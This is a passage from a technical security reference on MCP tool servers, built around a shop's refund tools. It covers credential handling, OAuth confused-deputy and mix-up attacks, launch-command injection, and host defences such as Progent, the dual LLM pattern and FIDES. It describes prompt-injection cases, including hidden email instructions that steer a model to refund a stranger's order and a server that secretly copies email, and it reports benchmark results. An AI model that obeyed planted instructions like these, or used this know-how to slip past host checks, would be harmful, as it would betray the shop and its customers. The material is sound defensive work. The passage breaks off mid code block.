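The results for real tools favour DCIChecker because 192 of the 197 mismatches came from its own alerts. The artificial examples are a fairer test, but the researchers based them on the same list of mismatch types that DCIChecker uses. Even so, the other scanners' low scores show that a clean report from a general security scanner is weak evidence that a description is accurate, since these programs mostly look for other faults.

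A scan also has to cover the files that the team's host will run. Anyone who scanned Postmark's GitHub repository would have examined legitimate code, while the extra line was in the npm package of the same name. The team should repeat the scan for each update. Comparing the new version with the last approved one gives a reviewer much less to read.

Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-in-SoS*, used scanners to answer a different question: how many open-source servers contain known types of programming weakness? They ran two code analysers, CodeQL and Joern, on 222 Python servers from GitHub, each with more than 100 stars. They also ran a Cisco scanner on some of the servers, limited to five files per project. They reported 15,962 findings in total and found at least one weakness in 191 servers (86 per cent).

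More than half of the findings concerned missing or faulty checks on who is calling and what they may do. These faults are serious in a server on the public internet but matter less in one that runs on a laptop and accepts calls only from the same machine. Many of the findings depend on 54 Joern queries that the researchers drafted with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers refined the queries until they ran reliably, but that doesn't show that the alerts are correct.

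The study also assigns each server a risk score. For each weakness, it multiplies general ratings of likelihood and severity from two public catalogues by the number of ways the weakness can arise and the number of consequences it can have. It then combines these scores with the number of findings in the server. Of the 191 servers with findings, 47.6 per cent were in the "High" band and 18.3 per cent in "Very High". The researchers scaled the scores from 0 for the lowest in the sample to 100 for the highest, so a "High" score is high compared with the other servers and doesn't give the probability of an attack.

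None of this measures whether a server's descriptions are accurate. A tool described as running any database query can have many weaknesses and still match its description. The added line in `postmark-mcp` used an ordinary feature of email, so a search for programming weaknesses might well have missed it.

### What a registry review covers

A registry can examine servers before listing them, and Shi and colleagues recommend that registries require evidence that descriptions match the code. But this review soon goes out of date. Bharti followed the official MCP registry for 89 days in 2026 and found that 11.9 per cent of server records changed within 30 days. The descriptions changed less often, at 3.3 per cent.

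Each of these descriptions summarises a whole server in at most 100 characters. The registry data doesn't include the tool definitions that a server sends to clients, or show what its code does, so 3.3 per cent isn't an estimate of how often tools change.

Bharti also tested whether reviewers could save work by focusing on the servers that had changed most often. The top 5 per cent included only about a fifth of the known servers whose descriptions changed next, mainly because few servers had any history of such changes. New servers, which accounted for roughly half of description changes, had no history. Bharti recommends checking again whenever a description's hash changes, and checking the whole registry regularly.

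A warning database can help once somebody has discovered an attack. The OSV entry for `postmark-mcp` appeared on 26 September 2025, a day after Koi's report. Software that consulted the database could have blocked the package from then on, but the entry would have come too late for anyone who had installed version 1.0.16 the week before.

### Running the tool under observation

A team can also run a server in a sandbox, an isolated environment without real customer data, and record which files it opens and which network addresses it contacts. This record might not have exposed the hidden recipient in `postmark-mcp`. If the recipient was part of the normal request to Postmark, the server contacted the same service as before, and the tester would have had to read the request or look up the recipients in the mail service's log.

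Chen and colleagues automated a narrower test that examines only a tool's responses. When a team first accepts a tool, the software sends it up to 512 valid inputs and stores the answers, leaving out details that are bound to vary, such as timestamps. Later it repeats a random selection of the inputs and compares the answers. If the tool now answers differently for a fraction *p* of inputs, the probability that *m* random inputs reveal at least one difference is about 1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*. For a change that affects one input in twenty, 8 inputs have a 34 per cent chance of revealing it and 64 have a 96 per cent chance. The selection must be secret, because a hostile server that knew it could give the old answers to those inputs and new answers to all others.

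The software has to allow for harmless variation, so it doesn't reject a tool for every difference it finds. Its original rule was too tolerant. In one test, changes to one input in twenty got past it on 14 of 22 local tools, even when the software checked every stored input. The researchers added a stricter rule, which rejected every replacement that differed from the stored answers by more than the tool's normal variation. They designed this rule after seeing the first results, so it needs a test on new tools.

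Another test of the method gave an agent 16 tasks and replaced some of its tools with versions that returned wrong values. The agent received at least one wrong value in 15 tasks without the check and in 9 with it. All the remaining errors came from two tools whose changes the stored inputs didn't trigger. One accepted only seven different inputs, and the other depended on data that the test inputs hadn't created. The agent's score for completing the tasks was perfect with and without the wrong values, so a user can't conclude from a finished task that the tools worked correctly.

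Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this method can't detect a leak that leaves the responses unchanged, and `postmark-mcp` seems to have had such a leak. The method is also impractical to run on live tools that change things. To send 512 test refunds without using a live payments server, for example, the team needs a test account or a copy of the server in a sandbox.

### What can the shop check on a remote server?

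Much depends on whether the shop has the files that will run:

| Question | Local open-source server | Remote server |
|---|---|---|
| Has the definition changed? | Compare fingerprints | Compare fingerprints |
| Does the code match the description? | Read or scan the installed files | The shop can't check |
| Has the code changed? | Compare hashes of the package and its dependencies | The shop can't check, unless the responses change |
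| Where does the server send data? | Record its network traffic in a sandbox | The shop can't check |
| Does the tool still give the same answers? | Repeat test inputs | Repeat test inputs, if the operator allows it |

Large studies of source code can't confirm what remote servers do either, since operators may run a different version of the code. Padilla points out that VIPER-MCP didn't test any deployed servers.

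The protocol does little to help a client check a tool. Servers should now give their name and version with each result, but the operator writes this information and can leave it unchanged after an update. *MCP-38* lists as a separate threat the lack of any built-in way to verify a tool's definition, code or behaviour. The shop can ask for a contract or an independent audit, and it can limit the server's access, but its client can't confirm which code handles a particular refund.

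A local server can have the same problem if it does little of the work itself. Suppose the refund company offers an open-source package that forwards every call to the company's service. The shop can read and pin all of the package's code and confirm that it sends the order number, amount and reason to the company, but the shop can't see what the service does with them.

Sometimes the shop can check a tool's effects in records that the tool's operator doesn't control. Koi advised users of `postmark-mcp` to search their email logs for the hidden recipient. The shop can compare each reported refund with its own payment statements, which would reveal a wrong amount or an extra refund. The statements wouldn't show whether the company had kept or sold what the customer wrote about the broken mug.

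## Where should a tool get its permissions and secrets?

The shop can't inspect the code behind the refund company's server, but it can limit what that server can do. The shop's own payments server needs limits too, since a model can call it with the wrong order or on a stranger's instructions. Both servers depend on secrets, such as passwords, access tokens and API keys (fixed strings that a service accepts as proof of permission). The shop's developers have to decide where to keep each secret, which programs can read it and what it lets them do.

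### Why the model shouldn't handle keys

Suppose the payments team gives `refund_order` a fourth argument, `processor_key`, and puts the payment processor's key in the support desk's system prompt so that the model can supply it. The refunds go through, but the key is now part of every conversation, so the host sends it to the model's vendor with each request and may save it with the chat history. The key can also appear in approval dialogs and in logs of tool calls.

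The model can also pass the key to other tools. A tool with a parameter called `system_prompt`, like the one in Pearcy's test, could obtain the key along with the rest of the support desk's instructions. The key would spread in much the same way if the support worker pasted it into the chat instead.

The model doesn't need the processor's key to do its job, because it never has to choose between two keys. It may have to choose between two open returns, so the handle belongs among the arguments. Anyone with a copy of the key can also use it, while a stolen handle is useless if the server checks who owns it.

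### Four ways to supply a secret

Each of these methods keeps the secret out of the arguments:

| Method | Where the secret is | What it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment variable | In the server's process, and often in a configuration file | A local server with one user | The key may stay valid for years, and other programs may be able to read the file |
| Token on the request | In the client, which sends it with each call | Identifying the caller | The server may not use it at the payment processor |
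| Separate token for the upstream service | On the server, one for each user | Acting at another service with one user's permissions | The server has to store and renew many tokens |
| Secret store | In a separate system that releases the key to the server | Replacing and auditing keys in one place | The server can misuse the key once it has it |

A server often needs more than one method. For example, the payments server can identify the support worker from the token on the request, and pay the refund with the processor's key from a secret store.

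Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) reports that most MCP servers received their credentials through environment variables or command-line arguments, often from a configuration file that the host managed. The company saw this in the official servers for Google Maps, Postgres and GitLab. Anyone who can read such a file can copy the keys. Command-line arguments are riskier because many operating systems show them in the list of running programs.

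Long-lived keys are common outside MCP too. According to Okta's *The Secrets Agentic AI Leaves Behind*, three in four plugins for Microsoft Security Copilot can use one. An administrator uploads the key to Microsoft, and Copilot sends it in a header with every request to the protected service. The model doesn't write the key, but anyone who gets a copy can use it until someone replaces it.

Security advice differs on whether credentials should pass through the client. Trend Micro's *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials* considers passing them through the client the safest method in theory, if developers implement it correctly, and warns that a key set on the server may give users more access than they need. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) forbids passing a third-party service's credentials through the client when the user grants the server access to that service. It addresses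 Trend Micro's concern by having the server keep a separate token for each user. That protects the third-party credentials from a careless client, but it makes the server a more attractive target, since it holds everyone's tokens.

### What 5,205 README files show

The most widely cited figures on how MCP servers get their credentials come from *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025), a survey by the security company Astrix. GitHub's search returns at most 1,000 results per query, so the researchers combined many narrow searches, sorted by popularity, and found 5,205 projects. They then used a language model to assess from each project's README whether it was a real MCP server, which credentials it needed and how it received them. About 30 per cent of the projects were not real servers.

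| Credentials described in the README | Share of servers |
|---|---|
| API keys or personal access tokens | About 53% |
| OAuth | About 8.5% |
| Some credentials, type unclear | 26.4% |

These shares add up to 88 per cent, the proportion of servers that the model classified as needing credentials. Among servers whose type of credential it could identify, about 86 per cent used long-lived keys or tokens. But the type was unclear for many servers, and if all of those used OAuth, OAuth's share of all servers would be about 35 per cent instead of 8.5.

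Skverer estimates that the sample covers about 19 per cent of all MCP servers on GitHub and concludes that the results closely reflect reality. But that percentage assumes a total of 20,000 servers, which is a rough guess, and a large sample of popular projects can still differ from the rest. Skverer gives no error rate for the language model and acknowledges that it probably misjudged whether some servers need credentials. The survey also predates the current revision of the protocol by nine months.

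It also reports that 79 per cent of API keys reach the server through environment variables. Under the MCP specification, local servers should take their credentials from the environment, so this figure is less alarming than it may seem. The danger comes from unprotected configuration files and keys that nobody replaces, and a README can't show how users handle either.

Alongside the survey, Astrix released a program that fetches a key from a secret store (Amazon's, at the time) and starts the MCP server with the key in its environment, so the configuration file no longer contains the key. Skverer notes that this doesn't narrow the key's permissions or shorten its life, although the store can replace keys automatically. The program needs permission to read the store, so an attacker who controls the machine may be able to fetch the key the same way.

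### Refunds on somebody else's authority

The payment processor accepts any refund request that carries the shop's key, and the key covers every order. Suppose the payments server checks only that the order exists. A stranger who can call the server could then request a refund on Anna's order. The server would add the key and forward the request, and the processor would accept it as the shop's. The server is a confused deputy because it lets the stranger use the key's authority without having the key.

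Before using the key, the server has to check whether this caller may refund this order. Filling in the customer number from a verified login, as in the earlier example, makes that check possible. Storing the key more securely wouldn't help, because the server is supposed to have it.

An MCP server can read a user's identity from the token if it uses the authorization rules in Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the June 2025 revision made optional. Schneider argues in *Why MCP security is different* that a server can't tell which user made a request, because the protocol doesn't inherently carry that information from the host. This is true of servers that don't use the authorization rules. It is also true when a host logs in once with a shared account and uses that token for forty support workers, because their requests all appear to come from one caller with everybody's permissions.

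A token also can't show what the user wanted. If a customer's email contains hidden instructions to refund order A-1907, the model may make the call under the support worker's login. She is allowed to refund any order, so the server's check passes.

Model Context Protocol's security guide uses "confused deputy" for a narrower attack on the login process. Suppose the payments server lets staff connect their own accounts at the payment processor. The processor knows the payments server by one fixed ID, and new applications can register with the payments server automatically. An attack could then go as follows:

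1. The support worker connects her account. The processor stores a cookie in her browser to record that she approved the payments server.
2. An attacker registers an application with the payments server, gives their own web address for replies, and sends her a link that starts a login for this application.
3. She clicks the link. The processor finds the cookie and skips its consent page.
4. The payments server sends an authorization code, a short-lived string that an application can exchange for an access token, to the attacker's address.
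5. The attacker exchanges the code and can now use the processor through the payments server as if they were the support worker.

The processor's cookie shows that she approved the payments server, but she never approved the attacker's application. The guide therefore requires the payments server to show its own consent page for each new application before it sends her to the processor. The page must give the application's name, the permissions it requests and the address that will receive the reply. The server must also reject any login request whose reply address does not exactly match the registered one.

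### Tokens for one server

With MCP authorization, a separate authorization server issues the tokens, such as the shop's login system. If it uses the common JWT format, the support worker's token might contain these claims:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example-shop.com",
  "sub": "staff-217",
  "aud": "https://payments.example-shop.com/mcp",
  "scope": "orders:read refunds:create",
  "exp": 1791374700
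}
```

The `aud` (audience) claim names the server that a token is for. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires the client to send the server's address in a `resource` parameter when it requests a token, and requires the server to reject tokens issued for any other server. Suppose the parcel-tracking company also accepts staff logins from the shop's login system. It receives a token with every lookup, and a dishonest employee there could try one of those tokens at the payments server. The payments server would reject it because its `aud` claim names the parcel company. If the login system doesn't support the `resource` parameter, the server needs another way to confirm that a token was meant for it.

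The payments server must not forward the support worker's token to the payment processor either. If the processor accepted it, an employee could send the token directly to the processor and bypass the payments server's €100 limit. The processor might also log the refund under the wrong program, which would complicate an investigation. The payments server therefore needs a separate token or key for the processor. It can have the user log in at the processor, or it can exchange the incoming token for a new one that is valid only at the processor, if the processor supports this.

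The `exp` claim sets when the token expires. The specification recommends short lifetimes because tokens can leak through logs and stored copies, and requests with a stolen token look legitimate. A ten-minute token is of little use to someone reading last week's logs, but an API key from the same logs may still work.

### Checking who issued a login

A host may deal with many authorization servers, and a hostile one can use a mix-up attack to steal an authorization code issued by another. Suppose an attacker runs the login system of a parcel-tracking server. When the support worker tries to log in there, it redirects her browser to the shop's real login page, where she recognizes the page and signs in. The shop's login system returns an authorization code to the client. The client handles the code as if it came from the parcel company's login system, so it sends the code to the attacker,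 who can then exchange it for a token at the shop.

The current revision of Model Context Protocol adds a defence from an existing internet standard, RFC 9207. The login system includes its own address in the reply, in a field called `iss`. The client must compare this with the address it recorded at the start before it sends the code anywhere. In the example, the client expected the parcel company's address but finds the shop's, so it stops.

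An older protection called PKCE doesn't prevent the attack. With PKCE, the client generates a secret at the start of the login and must present it when exchanging the code. This stops an attacker who has only the code, but here the client sends the attacker both the code and the secret. The new check also has a gap because authorization servers are only advised to include `iss`. According to the security guide, the check can't protect a login at an honest server that omits `iss`.

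Client applications also receive their own credentials when they register with an authorization server. The current revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) requires clients to store these credentials under the issuer's address and never use them with another issuer, according to its list of changes. If an MCP server switches to a different authorization server, the client has to register again. Without this rule, a hostile MCP server could name a new authorization server and receive credentials issued by the old one.

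### Narrow permissions

The `scope` claim lists what the token permits. The support worker's token lets her read orders and create refunds, but it doesn't determine which refunds are valid. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that the MCP server still has to apply its own rules after checking the token's audience and scopes.

The Model Context Protocol's security guide recommends starting with few permissions and adding more when the user needs them. The payments team could define another scope, `refunds:large`, that the login system gives only to managers. When someone without it requests a €120 refund, the server refuses and names the missing scope in a `WWW-Authenticate` header. The client then sends the user back to the login system to request that scope. The request also leaves a record that investigators can use.

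Some servers undermine this by publishing a list of every scope they support. If the server's first refusal doesn't name a scope, the client requests everything on the list. A support worker who only wanted to look up an order might then see a consent page with a dozen permissions, and her token would be much more useful to a thief.

### Confirming a €120 refund

A manager whose token includes `refunds:large` can still be the victim of a model's mistake or a malicious email. The payments server can therefore request confirmation before it pays. Until the current revision, the server sent such a question to the client over an open connection. It now ends the first request with an interim result that contains the question:

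```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "input_required",
    "inputRequests": {
      "large_refund": {
        "method": "elicitation/create",
        "params": {
          "mode": "form",
          "message": "Refund €120.00 on order A-2076 to the card ending in 4417? Type the amount to confirm.",
          "requestedSchema": {
            "type": "object",
            "properties": {
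              "amount_eur": { "type": "number", "title": "Amount in euros" }
            },
            "required": ["amount_eur"]
          }
        }
      }
    },
    "requestState": "PROTECTED_STRING"
  }
}
```

The host shows the manager a form, which must make clear which server is asking and let her change her answer before she sends it. The client then repeats the original call under a new ID, with her answer attached (the usual `_meta` block is left out here):

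```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 8,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "refund_order",
    "arguments": {
      "order_id": "A-2076",
      "amount_cents": 12000,
      "reason": "Lamp arrived broken"
    },
    "inputResponses": {
      "large_refund": {
        "action": "accept",
        "content": { "amount_eur": 120 }
      }
    },
    "requestState": "PROTECTED_STRING"
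  }
}
```

The server verifies `requestState` with the checks described earlier, compares the typed amount with `amount_cents`, and pays the refund. If the model had written 1200000 by mistake, the question would have shown €12,000.00, and a manager who typed 120 anyway would have triggered an error instead of a payment. A yes-or-no box would be easier to approve without reading. The team also shouldn't give the field a default value, because the specification recommends that clients fill in defaults, which could let the manager confirm with one click.

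Her answer carries one of three actions: "accept" if she submitted the form, "decline" if she refused, and "cancel" if she closed the form without deciding or it failed to load. After a refusal, the server should report the refusal in the tool result, or the model may treat the failure as a technical problem and try again. After a cancellation, the server can offer to ask later. The server should pay only after an "accept".

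Some clients can't show forms, and a server must not send a question that the client hasn't declared it can handle. The protocol has an error code for a missing capability, -32021, which the payments server could return when such a client requests a refund above €100. If the server paid without confirmation instead, a caller could avoid the question by leaving `elicitation` out of the request's `_meta` block.

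Developers who upgrade an existing server may have to rewrite the code that asks users questions. In Model Context Protocol's TypeScript library, for example, the older `elicitInput` function raises an error on connections that use the current revision, so the tool has to return the question as its result instead. Returning the question this way also makes confirmation practical for servers that keep no connection open. The database company Supabase says in the protocol's release announcement that it plans to use elicitation to confirm the cost of a new project, or a query that would delete data.

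### Secrets that need a web page

Forms aren't suitable for secrets, because the client receives the answers and may log them. The specification forbids servers from using forms to request passwords, API keys, access tokens or payment credentials. Forms can collect a name or an email address if the user is willing to give it.

Suppose a customer's card has been cancelled and the shop wants to send her refund to a new one. The payments server can't ask for the card number in a form, but it can send a request in URL mode, which contains a web address and a short explanation. The host shows the customer the site's domain and asks whether to open it. If she agrees, she enters the card number on the payment page in her browser, so the number doesn't pass through the client or the model.

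In URL mode, an "accept" means only that the customer agreed to open the page. She might close it without entering anything. The client checks by repeating the original call, and the server either completes the refund or repeats its request. The sample refund call at the start of this reference wouldn't support URL mode, because it declares `"elicitation": {}`, which covers only forms, and a client has to list `url` explicitly.

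The server must not put personal data in the link or let the link alone log someone in, since other people may see it. It must also check that the person who opens the page is the person who made the request. Suppose an attacker asks the refund company's server to connect a payment account, receives the link and sends it to Anna. She recognises the company and logs in to her own account. Without that check, the server would store access to Anna's account under the attacker's name.

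Despite these rules, a dishonest server can still use a form to request a password. But users can recognize that any server requesting a secret in a form is violating the specification.

### The dispute over launch commands

To start a local server, the host runs a command from its configuration file:

```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "refunds": {
      "command": "python",
      "args": ["refund_server.py"]
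    }
  }
}
```

Unless the host restricts it, the server runs with the user's rights, so it can read her documents, saved passwords and keys for other services, whatever is in its tool definitions. The MCP client library starts whatever program the `command` field names. If that program isn't an MCP server, the library reports an error, but only after the program has run.

In April 2026, OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* called this a "critical, systemic vulnerability" in the official libraries. The company says its researchers ran commands on six live platforms and reported faults in more than 30 cases. It also claims ten CVE numbers, but its table of ten products contains only nine, one of them listed twice. The download count in the title is again a poor measure of actual use, and the company does not explain how it arrived at 200,000,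 its upper estimate of vulnerable installations.

The individual cases are better evidence. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* describes a hosted platform whose settings page offered only connections to remote servers. The platform's own server also accepted a launch command, much as the refund function accepted `skip_limit`. In a code editor, the agent could change its own configuration file, so instructions on a web page could lead it to add a malicious server, which then started immediately.

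OX Security reports that Anthropic called the behaviour "expected", declined to change it, and considers application developers responsible for filtering commands. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol has critical security flaw exposed* also reports the "expected" reply. The Model Context Protocol's maintainers take a similar position in their *Security Policy*, which points out that a malicious local server can already run any code once the client has started it.

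Anthropic is right that the fault arises in the application rather than the library. A library for starting local programs needs a command, and it can't check whether the user wanted that command or an attacker supplied it. Cantina's *How Anthropic's MCP stdio model turns configuration into code execution* quotes the relevant source code and finds that an attack also needs an application that lets untrusted input reach the command. An ordinary tool call can't change the command by itself, so OX Security's claim that every system built on the libraries is exposed is too broad.

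OX Security is right that many developers made the same mistake, which suggests that the danger wasn't obvious. Anyone who controls the `command` field in a settings file effectively controls the user's account, but the field looks like ordinary configuration. The company proposed a setting, `allow_unsafe_command_execution`, that developers would have to switch on before using commands from outside their own code. Some would switch it on without much thought, but reviewers could at least search for it.

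Its other proposal, a list of permitted commands in the official libraries, is weaker. One product that OX Security tested already had such a list, and the researchers bypassed it in one step with an option of a permitted program. Programs such as `python` run other code, so permitting them by name permits almost anything. A useful list has to specify the whole command, including its arguments, but the library's developers can't know which servers a particular company has approved. Cantina recommends that each application keep a catalogue of approved servers, let the user choose one by name, and look up the command itself.

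### Restricting a local server

Even an approved command can start a server that becomes malicious after an update. The Model Context Protocol's security guide therefore recommends that clients run local servers in a sandbox with little access by default and let users grant more. If an application can install a local server with one click, the guide requires it to first show the exact command in full and get the user's consent, although most users can't tell from the command what the program will do.

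The vendor Archestra's *MCP STDIO Command Injection* recommends three restrictions: no access to the user's home folder, no outgoing connections except permitted ones, and only the environment variables that the server needs. With Docker, a common program for isolating software, the shop could start the refund company's local package like this:

```sh
docker run --rm -i \
  --read-only \
  --cap-drop ALL \
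  --network refund-only \
  --env REFUND_API_KEY \
  refund-company/mcp-server@sha256:DIGEST
```

The container has its own file system, and the command doesn't connect it to any of the user's folders. `--read-only` prevents the server from changing its own files, and `--cap-drop ALL` removes special system privileges. The only secret the server receives is `REFUND_API_KEY`. The digest at the end pins the exact version. The shop has to set up the `refund-only` network first, with a proxy that allows connections only to the refund company's address. An ordinary Docker network would let the server contact any site.

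These restrictions would stop the package from reading the support worker's saved passwords, but it could still misuse `REFUND_API_KEY`, so the shop should also limit what the key can do. If the refund company supports it, the key could allow refunds of up to, say, €500 a day and no payouts to new accounts. A stolen key could then cost the shop at most €500 a day until someone noticed.

A local process is also a poor choice once several people share a server. Archestra points out that the local connection assumes a single trusted caller, and recommends HTTP with a login for any server with more than one user. If the whole support team used one local server, every refund would run under the same key, and the server couldn't distinguish a support worker's requests from her manager's.

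## What can the host application block?

A daily limit on the refund company's key caps what the shop can lose, but neither the limit nor the company's server can distinguish a refund the support worker requested from one that a customer's email led the model to make. The host has both the conversation and the call's arguments before the call is sent, and no later program has both. The host can stop a call and ask the user, apply fixed rules, or track where each value came from.

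### How many applications ask before running a tool?

Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, looked for such safeguards in 1,723 open-source hosts on GitHub. A language model read up to 20 source files from each application and recorded which controls they contained:

| Control | Share of applications |
|---|---|
| Logs of at least some MCP activity | 90.8% |
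| A list of enabled servers or tools, which the user sets in advance | 77.2% |
| An approval step that holds a call until the user answers | 37.2% |
| Neither a list nor an approval step | 20.0% |

In the 62.8 per cent of applications without an approval step, an enabled tool runs as soon as the model requests it. NextChat, a chat application, passes the request to the server and only logs it. ChatMCP shows a dialog that stays open until the user allows or cancels the call. 5ire lets the user allow a tool once, always or never. It counts as having an approval step, although a user who chooses "always" isn't asked again. The share of calls that a person reviews could therefore be much lower than the 37.2 per cent of applications with an approval step, but the study doesn't measure it.

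The classification seems reliable. When the researchers checked 30 applications by hand, 96.5 per cent of the model's labels were correct. The model may have missed some approval steps, because it recorded only those clearly shown in the files it received. Almost a third of the sample is developer tools and infrastructure, where an approval dialog may not make sense. The study doesn't cover closed-source applications such as Claude Desktop or count how many people use each application, so it doesn't show how many people use applications without an approval step.

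### Does approval work?

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) warns that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) calls this problem "confirmation fatigue". Neither paper measures the effect, so its size in tool approval is uncertain.

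There is a simple reason to expect it, though. Suppose the support worker approves 40 calls a day and one call in 10,000 is harmful. She would see a harmful call about once every 250 working days, and by then she would have clicked "Allow" on thousands of good calls without any practice at spotting an attack.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect people to find it fairly easy to review an outgoing email on a desktop screen but much harder through a voice assistant. Even a careful reader could miss data hidden in the email as non-printing characters.

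Approval should work better if the host asks for it less often. The host could run order lookups without asking and request approval only for refunds. But an action can look safer than it is. An email to a colleague doesn't send data outside the company, but the agent could use it to ask the colleague to approve something dangerous.

### Fixed rules on tools and values

A host can decide most calls by rule and save its questions for the rest. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a program of that name, which compares every tool call with a written policy before the tool runs. (They aren't the team behind DCIChecker.) Each rule allows or forbids one tool under conditions on its arguments. For the request "refund the mug on order A-1842", a policy in a simplified form of Progent's notation could be:

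```text
forbid refund_order
  when { 10000 < amount_cents }
  fallback: request user inspection

allow refund_order
  when { order_id == "A-1842"
         and 0 < amount_cents and amount_cents <= 1850
         and reason in ["damaged", "late", "wrong item", "other"] }
```

Progent tries the "forbid" rules first, then the "allow" rules, and blocks any call that matches none of them:

| Call | Result |
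|---|---|
| A-1842, 1850 cents, "damaged" | The host sends it |
| A-1907, 1850 cents, "damaged" | No rule matches, so the host blocks it and tells the model why |
| A-1842, 12000 cents, "damaged" | The host asks the support worker |
| A-1842, 1850 cents, the customer's phone number as the reason | No rule matches, so the host blocks it |

A persuasive email can't change the outcome of these comparisons, even if it changes what the model writes. The last row also shows that the host can restrict a field that the refund company's own schema leaves as free text.

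Nobody could write a new policy by hand for every request, so Progent has a language model write one from the user's request before the agent reads anything else. The support worker's request contains the order number but no price, so the first policy might allow up to €100. The model could lower the limit to €18.50 once an order lookup has returned the price.

These updates are risky because the lookup result may also contain an attacker's text. Progent applies a new policy automatically only if it allows no call that the old policy blocked. To check this, Progent uses a solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be true, to search for such a call. The solver finds none when the limit drops from €100 to €18.50. If the model has added A-1907 because of an attacker's note on the order, the solver finds a refund on A-1907 that the old policy would have blocked, and the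 change needs approval.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel, Slack and office tasks in which tool results contain planted instructions. With GPT-4o as the agent, Progent cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. On a second benchmark, ASB, the share fell from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent. Many of the remaining failures involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of useful ones.

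The 1.0 per cent attack success rate assumes a careless user who approves every change to the policy. No attack succeeded with a careful reviewer, but that reviewer followed the researchers' idea of good security habits, so this wasn't a test of ordinary users. The difference between the two results is small because the rules had already stopped most attacks, which is encouraging if people get tired of reviewing changes. Only 6 per cent of policy updates needed approval.

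Progent cannot block an attack that stays within the rules. Its evaluation left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different hotel, because the user's task permits either booking. Under the refund policy, an email could still make the model write "damaged" when the parcel was only late. Progent also checks calls one at a time, so two identical refunds of €18.50 would both pass unless the policy changed in between.

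*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that the guarantees are only as good as the policy, and that handwritten policies often contain mistakes. Rules on tool calls don't cover the model's reply. If the reply contains an image whose web address includes the customer's phone number, the host sends the number to the image's server when it loads the image, without any tool call. The host has to block such images separately.

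### Planning before reading

Rules limit the damage after an email has misled the model. Another approach is to have the model choose its actions before it reads the email. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful effects. They describe six ways to build an agent like this:

| Pattern | How a refund assistant could use it | What hostile text can still change |
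|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Nothing, if the text is in a result |
| Plan, then execute | The model lists its tool calls before it opens the email | The values in those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each email and answers only yes or no | The answer for that email |
| Dual LLM | One model plans without reading the email, and another reads it without access to tools | The text that the second model returns |
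| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls the tools and the reading model | The values the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The host deletes the customer's message once the model has turned it into a structured request | The structured request |

The dual LLM pattern, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023, would handle the mug like this:

1. The planning model receives the support worker's request and the tool definitions.
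2. It calls a tool that fetches the customer's email. The host stores the text under the name `$EMAIL` and gives the planning model only that name.
3. The planning model has the second model find the reason for the refund in `$EMAIL`. The host stores the answer as `$REASON`.
4. The planning model calls `refund_order` for A-1842 with `$REASON` as an argument, and ordinary software puts in the stored text just before the call.

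If the email contains an instruction to refund A-1907, only the second model receives it, and that model can't call tools. The email can still influence `$REASON`. For example, the second model might copy a phone number from the email into `$REASON`, and the planning model wouldn't detect this because it never receives the text.

The main drawback is reduced flexibility. If the support worker types "read this email and do whatever the customer needs", the model can't plan the calls in advance, because they depend on what the email says. The patterns also protect less when the user is the attacker, as can happen on the shop's public website, where the customer writes the request that the model bases its plan on. For a customer-service chatbot, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues instead consider the action selector and context minimisation, along with a login so that one customer can't return another's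 order.

Their paper presents designs and ten case studies but reports no attack or completion rates. Costa and colleagues tested a simple defense related to these patterns, in which a model chooses the tools it needs at the start and the host disables the rest. This cut the number of successful attacks on AgentDojo from 152 to 20. The remaining attacks can misuse a tool that the task needs. For example, someone who wants a false refund could still try to misuse `refund_order`, because it has to stay enabled.

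### Labels that follow the data

Data-flow tracking deals with the values that a fixed plan leaves unspecified. The host attaches labels to each value and checks them before every tool call. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, uses one label to record whether an untrusted source could have influenced the value and another to record who may read it.

When the host combines two values, the result is untrusted if either value is untrusted, and only people allowed to read both values can read the result. If Anna, Ben and Carla can read one document, and Ben, Carla and David can read another, only Ben and Carla can read a summary of both.

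Suppose the support desk uses the outside company's refund tool and labels its data like this:

| Data | Trusted? | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Order number in the support worker's request | Yes | Anyone |
| Price in the shop's order record | Yes | The shop and the refund company |
| Staff note about two disputed card payments | Yes | The shop |
| The customer's email | No | The shop and the customer |

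FIDES hides a value from the planning model if its label is stricter than that of the conversation so far. The model works with variable names, as in the dual LLM pattern. A plan for the mug might be:

```text
get_order(order_id="A-1842")
read_email(order_id="A-1842")
query_llm(prompt="Why does the customer want a refund?",
          input=#read_email_0.body,
          output=enum["damaged", "late", "wrong item", "other"])
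refund_order(order_id="A-1842",
             amount_cents=#get_order_0.price_cents,
             reason=#query_llm_0)
```

The host allows the last call only if the decision to make it comes from trusted data and everyone who will receive an argument is allowed to read that argument.

The decision passes because the planning model received the support worker's request but not the email. The order number passes because anyone may read it, and the price passes because the refund company is among its permitted readers. The reason comes from the email, which the refund company may not read, so a strict policy would block the reason. But the second model could return only one of four words, so its answer carries at most 2 bits, and the shop can make an exception for answers that small. With that exception, the host sends the call.

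Now suppose the refund company's schema asks for "any background that may help our reviewers", and the model puts the staff note in `reason`:

```text
refund_order(order_id="A-1842",
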